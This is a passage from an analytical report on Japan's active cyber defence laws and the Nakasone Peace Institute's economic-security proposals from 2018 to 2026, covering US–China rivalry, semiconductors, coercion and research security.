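The strategy promised to stop serious cyber attacks before they happened and to limit the damage from those that did. Osawa called for a basic law on cyber security in the *Nikkei* on 20 December 2022, four days after the cabinet adopted the strategy. Parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence more than two years later, on 16 May 2025, and in July a new National Cybersecurity Office replaced the government's cyber security centre.

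The laws require operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks. They let the government collect communications data that may reveal an attack, and they let the police access and disable computers used in attacks, even abroad. The armed forces may do the same against especially organised attacks from overseas. The power to disable computers had to take effect within 18 months of promulgation, by November 2026, and data collection has to begin by November 2027.

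None of this covers disinformation. In 2023 the government gave the job of analysing foreign disinformation to the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office, which is separate from the cyber security office. The divided responsibility that Osawa had complained about therefore remained after the reform he had supported.

### Privacy, truth and attribution

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and critics objected that searching internet traffic for attacks would intrude on ordinary users. Supporters replied that the laws exclude traffic that stays within Japan and that software selects only technical data, such as internet addresses, not the content of messages. An independent committee supervises the collection and must normally approve an operation against an attacker's computer in advance. These safeguards limit what the government can collect, but many Japanese people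 use foreign services every day, so their traffic crosses the border and falls outside the exclusion. The safeguards also depend heavily on whether the committee has the staff and technical knowledge to challenge the agencies it supervises.

Osawa also saw a danger in the powers he had spent 2022 arguing for. On 21 December that year, the *Asahi Shimbun* published his comment under a headline urging people to watch for officials exceeding their powers.

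Disinformation raises a different problem, because someone has to decide what is false. One expert told the government in 2022 that official fact-checking would backfire and that private organisations should do it. ROLES warned that measures against disinformation could easily turn into control of information, and asked the government to study how other democracies protect free expression. Nagasako's emphasis on public education largely avoids the problem, but her 2025 proposal to restrict media and accounts that spread false information would require a regulator to rule on what they had posted. A government that bought Sakana AI's truth-checking tool would face the same problem, particularly when its own statements were in dispute.

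Attacks are also hard to attribute. In the Nakasone Peace Institute's *NPI Quarterly Volume 14 Number 3* (2023), Osawa described a flood of traffic on 6 September 2022 that disrupted government websites, regional banks and the subways of three cities. Killnet, a pro-Russian hacker group, claimed responsibility. Osawa strongly suspected the Russian state, because the attack came during a large military exercise in the Russian Far East, on the day Vladimir Putin went to watch it. The timing is suggestive, but the exercise lasted a week and Killnet had its own political reasons to attack a country that supported Ukraine.

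Defenders of the new powers can answer that stopping an attack does not require proof of who ordered it. The police need to know which computer is causing the harm, which is usually easier to establish. But the computer may belong to a hospital or a small firm in another country that does not know hackers are using it. The laws require consultation with the foreign minister before an operation abroad, which reduces the diplomatic risk but does little for the computer's owner if the operation goes wrong.

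## US–China technology competition and Japan's economic security

Six documents from 2018 to 2025 contain the institute's main advice on economic security. The first is a note by one researcher, and the next two are study-group reports. The institute issued the last three in its own name in April 2023, May 2024 and June 2025.

### Trade rules and the "new cold war"

In October 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence denounced China over trade, technology and human rights, and newspapers began to write of a new cold war. A month later, *「中国製造 2025」と米中「新冷戦」* (杣谷 2018) examined the industrial plan at the centre of the dispute. "Made in China 2025" set targets in ten fields, including information technology, robots, aircraft and new materials, as a step towards making China the world's leading manufacturing power by 2049. The United States was demanding in trade talks that China withdraw the plan.

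杣谷, a researcher at the institute, thought that Americans feared losing their economic and military lead, because advanced weapons depend on the same technology as advanced industry. In 2000 the United States filed 40 percent of the world's international patent applications and China filed 0.8 percent. By 2017 their shares were 23.2 and 20.1 percent. 杣谷 also had some sympathy for China's case. Japan had supported chosen industries during its rise, and China could see the American demand as denying it a right that richer countries had used.

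The note advised Japan to ease the dispute through trade rules by helping to reform the World Trade Organization (WTO), concluding an Asian trade agreement that included China, and enlarging the Trans-Pacific trade pact now known as the CPTPP, which the United States had abandoned before it took effect. This advice does not fully fit the note's diagnosis, because rules that limit tariffs and subsidies cannot settle which country will lead. 杣谷 expected the rivalry to outlast any deal between the two governments.

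### Two study groups in 2022

Two study groups at the Nakasone Peace Institute (中曽根康弘世界平和研究所) reported in March 2022. Kazuyuki Motohashi, a University of Tokyo professor, chaired the economic security group and wrote its report, *2021年度 経済安全保障研究会 報告書* (2022). The group ruled out favouring either the United States, Japan's ally, or China, whose economic importance was still growing.

It concentrated on strategic indispensability, one of the aims of the economic security bill then before parliament. Strategic indispensability means having technologies or products that other countries cannot easily replace, which discourages them from applying pressure. The bill also aimed for strategic autonomy, or avoiding excessive dependence on any one country for essential goods and technology. Others had developed these ideas earlier. Yuzo Murayama of Doshisha University published a book on economic security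 in 2003, and a study group at the PHP Institute, another Japanese think tank, centred its 2020 recommendations on strategic indispensability. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party took up both terms later that year.

Motohashi's group advised Japan to build reliable AI for the physical world, using good data from its factories, rather than copy the American and Chinese companies that train systems on vast amounts of internet data. It also recommended working openly with foreign researchers to catch up on algorithms. The group favoured international cooperation on quantum computing because the field was still in basic research. For semiconductors, it said Japan needed a strategy for making chips at home. But because a leading-edge factory costs so much, it wanted the government to weigh the benefits against the cost, even when spending for security.

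The group also saw that Japan needed foreign technology while trying to stop its own from leaking. Existing law controlled exports and investment, and the group asked whether Japan needed a broader framework. But it opposed general limits on foreign researchers and wanted restrictions only in sensitive fields. Japan's population is ageing and its scientific standing has fallen, so shutting out foreign talent would weaken the technology that the controls were meant to protect.

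Shin Kawashima's group on US–China relations expected the rivalry to last for decades but to vary by region and issue. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute, the group found that Americans were widely hostile to China but disagreed on strategy. Many Republicans wanted to wait for the Chinese system to weaken, while centrist Democrats hoped to moderate China's behaviour through competition and alliances. Joe Biden could not take the United States into the CPTPP without risking working-class votes. The group advised Japan to keep asking Washington what it wanted to achieve, and to press for more substantial American economic engagement in Asia.

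It also wanted a new framework for cooperation with China on problems such as ageing and the environment. China and Taiwan had both applied to join the CPTPP, and the group called this an opportunity. It said Japan should not admit China easily, but long negotiations would give Japan a chance to discuss how China runs its economy. The group was more worried about the cables and networks that China was building across Eurasia, which could change how information flows around the world. It advised Japan to offer countries there help with cyber security and to work with them on technical standards.

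### The ten proposals of 2023

On 25 April 2023 the institute published *経済安全保障に関する10の提言*, its first full statement on economic security. It began by rejecting a belief that had guided Western policy since the Cold War, that bringing Russia and China into the WTO would gradually make them more like the West. Russia had since invaded Ukraine, and China was using its growing wealth to build up its military and using its trade links to pressure other governments.

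The institute considered containing China or separating from it completely unrealistic, because China is too large a part of the world economy. It contrasted an economic logic, in which efficient markets make the decisions, with a security logic, in which a country pays for safety that markets do not provide. The two support each other, since defence needs a strong economy and trade needs peace, but taking either to its limit sacrifices the other. If Japan made every essential good at home, for example, it would become poorer and eventually less able to defend itself. Nobody can calculate how much to spend on safety, because nobody knows how likely a crisis is.

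Its first proposal was a new trading order among countries that trusted one another to follow the rules, with the United States as the "hub". These countries would jointly punish any government that used trade to apply political pressure. Members would not have to be full democracies, and the order would not exclude any country in advance.

The institute proposed a Japanese law on countermeasures against economic coercion, and aid for smaller countries under pressure. The proposal was based on military deterrence, in which a threat of retaliation works only if the other side knows about it and would feel the effects. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan found substitutes and new suppliers, and won a WTO case in 2014, but these responses could not have deterred China beforehand. Small countries cannot deter China alone. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the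 name "Taiwan", Lithuanian exports to China in December 2021 were more than 90 percent lower than a year earlier, but the loss of this trade had little effect on China's economy.

The institute also proposed a Japanese version of DARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk research. DARPA gives about 100 programme managers wide powers for three to five years and accepts that most projects will miss their goals. The institute recognised that this would be hard to copy because Japanese researchers change employers less often than Americans do, so a manager might have no job to go to when the term ended.

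The institute worried that governments were all subsidising new semiconductor factories with little thought for total demand, in an industry that swings between shortage and glut. It wanted the state to invest through funds run by private professionals. It also wanted trusted countries to share data on their chip inventories so that a surplus in one could cover a shortage in another.

To prevent leaks, the institute also called for security clearances for company employees and stricter screening of foreign investment. It found a weakness in Japan's new system of secret patents, which let an inventor withdraw an application before the security review and then sell the invention abroad. If voluntary guidelines did not prevent this, the institute wanted the government to be able to impose secrecy without the inventor's consent.

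### Osawa and the Wilson Center

In July 2023 the Nakasone Peace Institute was one of three Japanese partners in a report on US–Japan economic security by the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. The US embassy in Tokyo paid for much of the project. Jun Osawa wrote the chapter on Japan's approach. His article "Chinese Dream of Digital Hegemony" appeared in the institute's journal, *Asia-Pacific Review*, in 2022.

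Osawa recommended that the two countries work together on cyber defence to protect their core technologies and essential infrastructure, and that they reduce their exposure to cuts in strategic supplies. This connects economic security with his work on active cyber defence, since export controls do not stop hackers from stealing technology. In the report's opening chapter, Shihoko Goto and Lucas Myers wrote more openly about differences between the allies, noting that Japanese companies feared American protectionism and that Japan did not want to separate its economy from China's. None of Osawa's main recommendations addressed the risk from American trade policy, which the institute took up two years later.

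### From imagined crisis to reform

The institute's next proposals, dated 14 May 2024, called for a change of mindset in government. The institute approved of Japan's new strategy and laws but thought officials were still designing programmes to save money and avoid failure. It wanted the government to take the lead where security required it, and to judge programmes by what they achieved.

The change would start with officials and companies imagining specific crises. The institute named four: a war over Taiwan, fighting over the Senkaku Islands (which Japan controls and China claims), economic coercion, and a loss of technology that left Japanese industry dependent on Chinese suppliers. It considered the last two the most urgent. The armed forces already trained for an attack, and the law set out the government's military powers at each stage, but Japan had no comparable preparation for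 trade, finance and supply chains.

The institute wanted think tanks to run simulations because officials and companies were too busy with daily work. It gave no worked example, but an exercise could simulate a rare-earth embargo. Participants would have to find out how much stock each company held and decide which factories should get it. They would also have to ask who had the power to make a carmaker give up magnets to a missile manufacturer, and they might well find that nobody did.

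The institute expected this experience to make ministries and companies more ready for reform. It wanted the government to strengthen its cyber defences and turn the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office into a larger intelligence bureau. It also wanted research agencies to fund bold projects that might fail. Ministries usually chose the lowest bidder, and the institute wanted them to pay several start-ups to build prototypes and then give the winner a bigger contract.

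The case for simulations is good, because an exercise can expose gaps that are hard to see in a strategy document. The institute was less convincing about what the simulations would lead to. An official who has learned that Japan is short of magnets still works under rules that punish waste, and a greater sense of danger does not change them. Think tanks, including the institute itself, would also gain work and influence from the plan.

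### How Japan could lose an essential product

In an annex to the 2024 proposals, the institute explained how China might take over industries in which Japan is strong. One example was older types of chip, which control power and simple functions in cars and machines. Carmakers cannot do without these chips, and Japanese, American and European companies still have a technical advantage in making them.

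The institute described China's strategy in three steps. China first obtains foreign technology, for example by telling companies they must produce in China if they want to sell there. It then subsidises overproduction until low prices drive foreign competitors out of the Chinese market and later the world market. Finally, it uses export controls to keep the technology at home. The institute had information that Chinese officials were privately telling carmakers to use Chinese chips and wanted 80 percent of the world market. It admitted that most Japanese companies could not confirm this.

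If China succeeded, Japan would lose its indispensability, because other countries would no longer need its chips, and its autonomy, because its own carmakers would have to buy from China. Japanese carmakers experienced some of this dependence in October 2025. After the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut production in North America.

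Companies can bring about such a loss even though none of them wants it. If a few Japanese firms make nearly all of a product and one takes its technology to China, all of them will eventually lose the business, so each has a reason to go first and earn a brief profit. Chinese buyers can add to the pressure by telling each firm that its rivals have already agreed. The institute compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which people acting separately in their own interest all end up worse off. It advised companies to check the buyers' claims with the government and to talk to one another.

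The institute believed export controls would not help much. They mainly cover technology with military uses, while China mostly wants ordinary materials, parts and production equipment, too many for the government to list. The institute proposed compulsory protection for a small number of vital private technologies, with official permission required for exports, background checks on staff and criminal penalties for leaks.

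### The United States as a source of uncertainty

Donald Trump's tariffs of April 2025 hit allies as well as rivals. On 30 June the Nakasone Peace Institute published new proposals based on discussions with policy officials. It wrote that the United States seemed to be breaking up the economic order it had built. The institute still regarded the US alliance as the foundation of Japan's security, but it wanted Japan to avoid relying too heavily on the United States by strengthening its own arms industry and widening the international market for Japanese equipment.

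For autonomy, Japan should find more sources of critical minerals and more places to refine them. For indispensability, it should aim to lead in AI, advanced computing, quantum technology and space, a policy the institute called "Run Faster". It should also persuade the European Union and others to join the CPTPP. Universities should assess the risk of leaks from each research project and take specific steps to reduce it.

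The institute's view of the United States had changed. In 2023 it wanted Washington at the centre of a new trading order, although it already noted that American objections had paralysed the WTO's appeals body. In 2025 it wanted Japan to defend trade rules that Washington was undermining. The institute issued both sets of proposals in its own name, so the difference is more than a change of author, and the tariffs are enough to explain it. The institute still saw Chinese coercion as the main economic threat, however, and its proposals on the alliance, only three months earlier, had warned against loud calls for independence from Washington.

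The earlier differences are harder to interpret because the writers covered different subjects. 杣谷 gave personal views on a trade dispute, Motohashi's group studied research policy, and Kawashima's group studied diplomacy. The doubts about open trade in 2023 may therefore reflect different authors as well as the war in Ukraine. Even in 2023, the institute still supported trade rules and continued business with China.

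The institute became more direct about China between its first two sets of proposals. In 2023 it thought official guidance to companies should describe the policies of countries such as China without formally listing those countries as targets. A year later it wanted the government to name the countries and companies of concern.

### What protection costs

Governments can easily support the wrong technologies. In its 2023 proposals, the Nakasone Peace Institute cited a Japanese centre that invested about ¥300 billion in research and recovered almost none of it. The institute proposed letting experienced private investors choose the projects. They may be better than officials at judging companies, but a factory built for a crisis may never make money in peacetime, so profit is a poor measure of its value. The institute's later call to put results ahead of cost could make waste harder to stop,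 because a ministry can describe almost any failure as a bold risk.

Restrictions on trade with China would also be costly. The institute accepted in 2024 that they hurt Japan more than they hurt countries with their own food and raw materials, and that they invite retaliation. It argued that companies should cut back only in sensitive areas and otherwise earn as much in China as security allowed, rather than simply choose between investing more and leaving. This is sensible, but it works best for companies with a clear technical lead. The institute did not estimate how much other companies would lose.

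The institute never fully answered the concern of Motohashi's group about closing off Japanese research. In 2025 it proposed project-by-project checks, which are much narrower than a general limit on foreign researchers. But in 2023 it had noted that Chinese law requires citizens to assist with intelligence work, and suggested that official information about countries with such laws could help companies justify background checks. Employers might respond by not hiring Chinese researchers at all, which would be the kind of closure the group had warned against.

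### Japanese law and policy in 2026

Japan's parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022, before the institute had issued any proposals on the subject in its own name. The act supports the supply of critical goods, lets the government vet equipment for essential infrastructure, funds advanced technology and keeps sensitive patent applications secret. A separate law on security clearances, which covers company employees, took effect in May 2025.

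Much of what the institute wanted has since happened, but others had usually asked for it first. The business federation Keidanren and both houses of parliament had called for work on security clearances in 2022, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered officials to prepare a law two months before the ten proposals appeared. The Defense Ministry opened a research institute partly modelled on DARPA in October 2024, but the cabinet had promised a new research body in December 2022. In October 2025 Sanae Takaichi's coalition agreed to create a national intelligence bureau and a committee to screen foreign investment. Both resemble the institute's proposals, but the coalition may have got the ideas elsewhere.

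The government has been bolder on semiconductors than Motohashi's group. It has committed well over ¥1 trillion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. In July 2023 it began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, after the United States restricted sales to China. The rules do not name China, but they show how hard it is for Japan to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing on technology.

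The government began preparing amendments to the 2022 act in November 2025. Its expert panel discussed draft recommendations on 30 January 2026, according to minutes published by the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), *「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第15回）議事要旨* (2026). The draft covered services needed to supply critical goods, support for strategic projects abroad, the protection of major hospitals and a new economic-security think tank. Members broadly supported it but shared some of the doubts about state direction, fearing that support for one way of providing a service might discourage companies from finding a better one. They also warned that companies could break competition law by sharing information, which is a risk for the institute's plan to have rival firms talk to one another.

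The main gap was in dealing with coercion. The European Union's law on countermeasures took effect in December 2023, but Japan still had no equivalent when the panel met. A member wanted rules that would let Japan retaliate openly. Earlier in the month of the meeting, China had banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, a member warned that China might stop all rare-earth exports to Japan. The member said Japan's dependence had fallen after 2010 but risen again because Chinese supplies were cheap. This supports the institute's argument that companies should not choose suppliers on price alone.

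The government was also preparing procedures for checking research projects for leaks, along with money to help funding agencies apply them. These plans resemble the institute's June 2025 advice, but the panel had already recommended action on research security in 2024.

On AI, the panel's draft emphasized systems that control robots and machines, much as Motohashi's group had proposed in 2022. A member with long experience in industry thought this emphasis was too strong, because companies were already using generative AI for research, design and patent applications. Officials added a reference to it. Other members said that Japan was far behind the United States and China in military AI and needed more computing power and the energy to run it. Japan's factory data may be hard for others to replace, which would give Japanese companies some indispensability, but they will not gain autonomy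 if they have to rent foreign models to use the data.
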